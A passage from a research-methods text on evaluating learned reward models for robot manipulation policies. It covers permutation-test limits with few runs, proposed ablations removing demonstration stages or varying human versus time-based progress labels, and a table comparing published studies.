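A run here means a separately trained policy, so 20 trials of one policy, or 20 saved versions from the same run, don't count as 20 runs. Splitting 20 runs evenly between four optimisers leaves five for each, which raises the limit for any one optimiser to 45 per cent. The limit applies only to the tasks and amount of training tested.

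Having few runs also limits comparisons between two rewards. An exact permutation test counts how many ways of dividing the runs between the two groups would give a difference at least as large as the observed one. With three runs per reward there are 20 possible divisions, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/20 = 0.10, however large the effect. With five runs per reward, the minimum is 2/252 ≈ 0.008, which is the value Luo and colleagues obtained in their first comparison of Robometer with the true reward.

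### A test for incomplete demonstrations

To test whether a reward model works when a stage is missing from the demonstrations, researchers have to remove that stage. Suppose there are 100 recorded demonstrations of the cup task, each with four stages: reaching, grasping, carrying and placing. Removing every example of placing also cuts the data from 400 recorded stages to 300, so a fair comparison needs a third condition with 300 recorded stages that include all four types.

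| Condition | Recordings | Recorded stages | Examples of placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 100 complete | 400 | 100 |
| Less data | 75 complete | 300 | 75 |
| Missing final stage | 100 without placing | 300 | 0 |

If policies succeed about as often with 75 complete recordings as with 100, but rarely with the shortened recordings, the missing stage is causing the failures. Researchers can repeat the comparison after removing other parts of the data, such as the middle of the task, one side of the table, one type of object or all failed attempts.

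The final stage should be missing only from the reward model's data. If the policy also learned to imitate the shortened recordings, it might fail even with a perfect reward, because its training data never showed how to place a cup. Every condition should therefore use the same starting policy. Another group trained on the true reward would show whether that policy can learn the final stage.

Reward models based on general vision-language models complicate this test, because their original training data probably contained many cups on shelves. That knowledge may be a good way to fill the gap. Researchers could find out how much the model relies on it by adding a task with an arbitrary goal, such as placing the cup upside down on a blue square. A written instruction could still reveal the goal, so they should run the test both with and without the instruction.

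### A test for the value of human annotation

To test fairly whether progress values from people produce a better reward than labels that are easier to collect, researchers would train the same network on the same videos twice, once with human values and once with elapsed time. They would also need to keep the conversion from score to reward, the optimiser and the number of training runs the same. A third version could use marks for stages and errors, since those take less work than direct progress values.

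The videos must include pauses, drops and unfinished attempts, because human and time-based labels may be almost the same in smooth, successful recordings, and the comparison would then show little difference. Many ReSTEP recordings contain marked errors, but every recording ends in success, so researchers would have to add failed attempts.

The main result should again be the policies' true success and the number of exploits. Testing the models' predictions against either human progress values or time-based labels would favour the model trained on that kind of label.

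A second comparison could hold annotation time constant instead of the set of videos. At the speeds Cao and colleagues measured, an annotator with 260 minutes could cover 100 minutes of video by assigning direct progress values, or about 173 minutes by marking stages and errors. Even if direct values are better for each video, they might be a poor use of an annotator's time.

### What published studies already do

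| Element of the tests | Studies that include it | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Independent true reward | Ibarz and colleagues; Luo and colleagues | Both measured it in a game or simulator during training |
| Frozen reward model | Ibarz and colleagues; Luo and colleagues | Neither reward model learned from direct human progress values alone |
| Rising optimisation pressure | Luo and colleagues | Two manipulation tasks |
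| Several optimisers and repeated runs | Luo and colleagues | At most eight runs per reward in the main experiments |
| Search for the highest-scoring behaviour | Reddy and colleagues | Simple simulated tasks, with labels from a program |
| Removal of a named stage | Schwarzer and colleagues | The reward model had learned the missing stages from other tasks |
| Same network with different labels | Cao and colleagues; *Event2Reward* | Their labels combined human marks with formulas |

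Luo and colleagues meet most of the requirements for a reward-hacking test. They mainly tested Robometer, whose progress labels depend largely on a frame's position in a recording, so their results don't show whether human values would have prevented the exploit.

One experiment could combine all three tests by training reward models on human or time-based labels, with or without the final stage. With 20 policies for each of the four combinations and 5,040 attempts per policy, it would take 403,200 attempts. That is practical in a simulator but not on a single robot arm, so a laboratory could run the full experiment in simulation and then test a sample of the policies on a real robot, as Luo and colleagues did.
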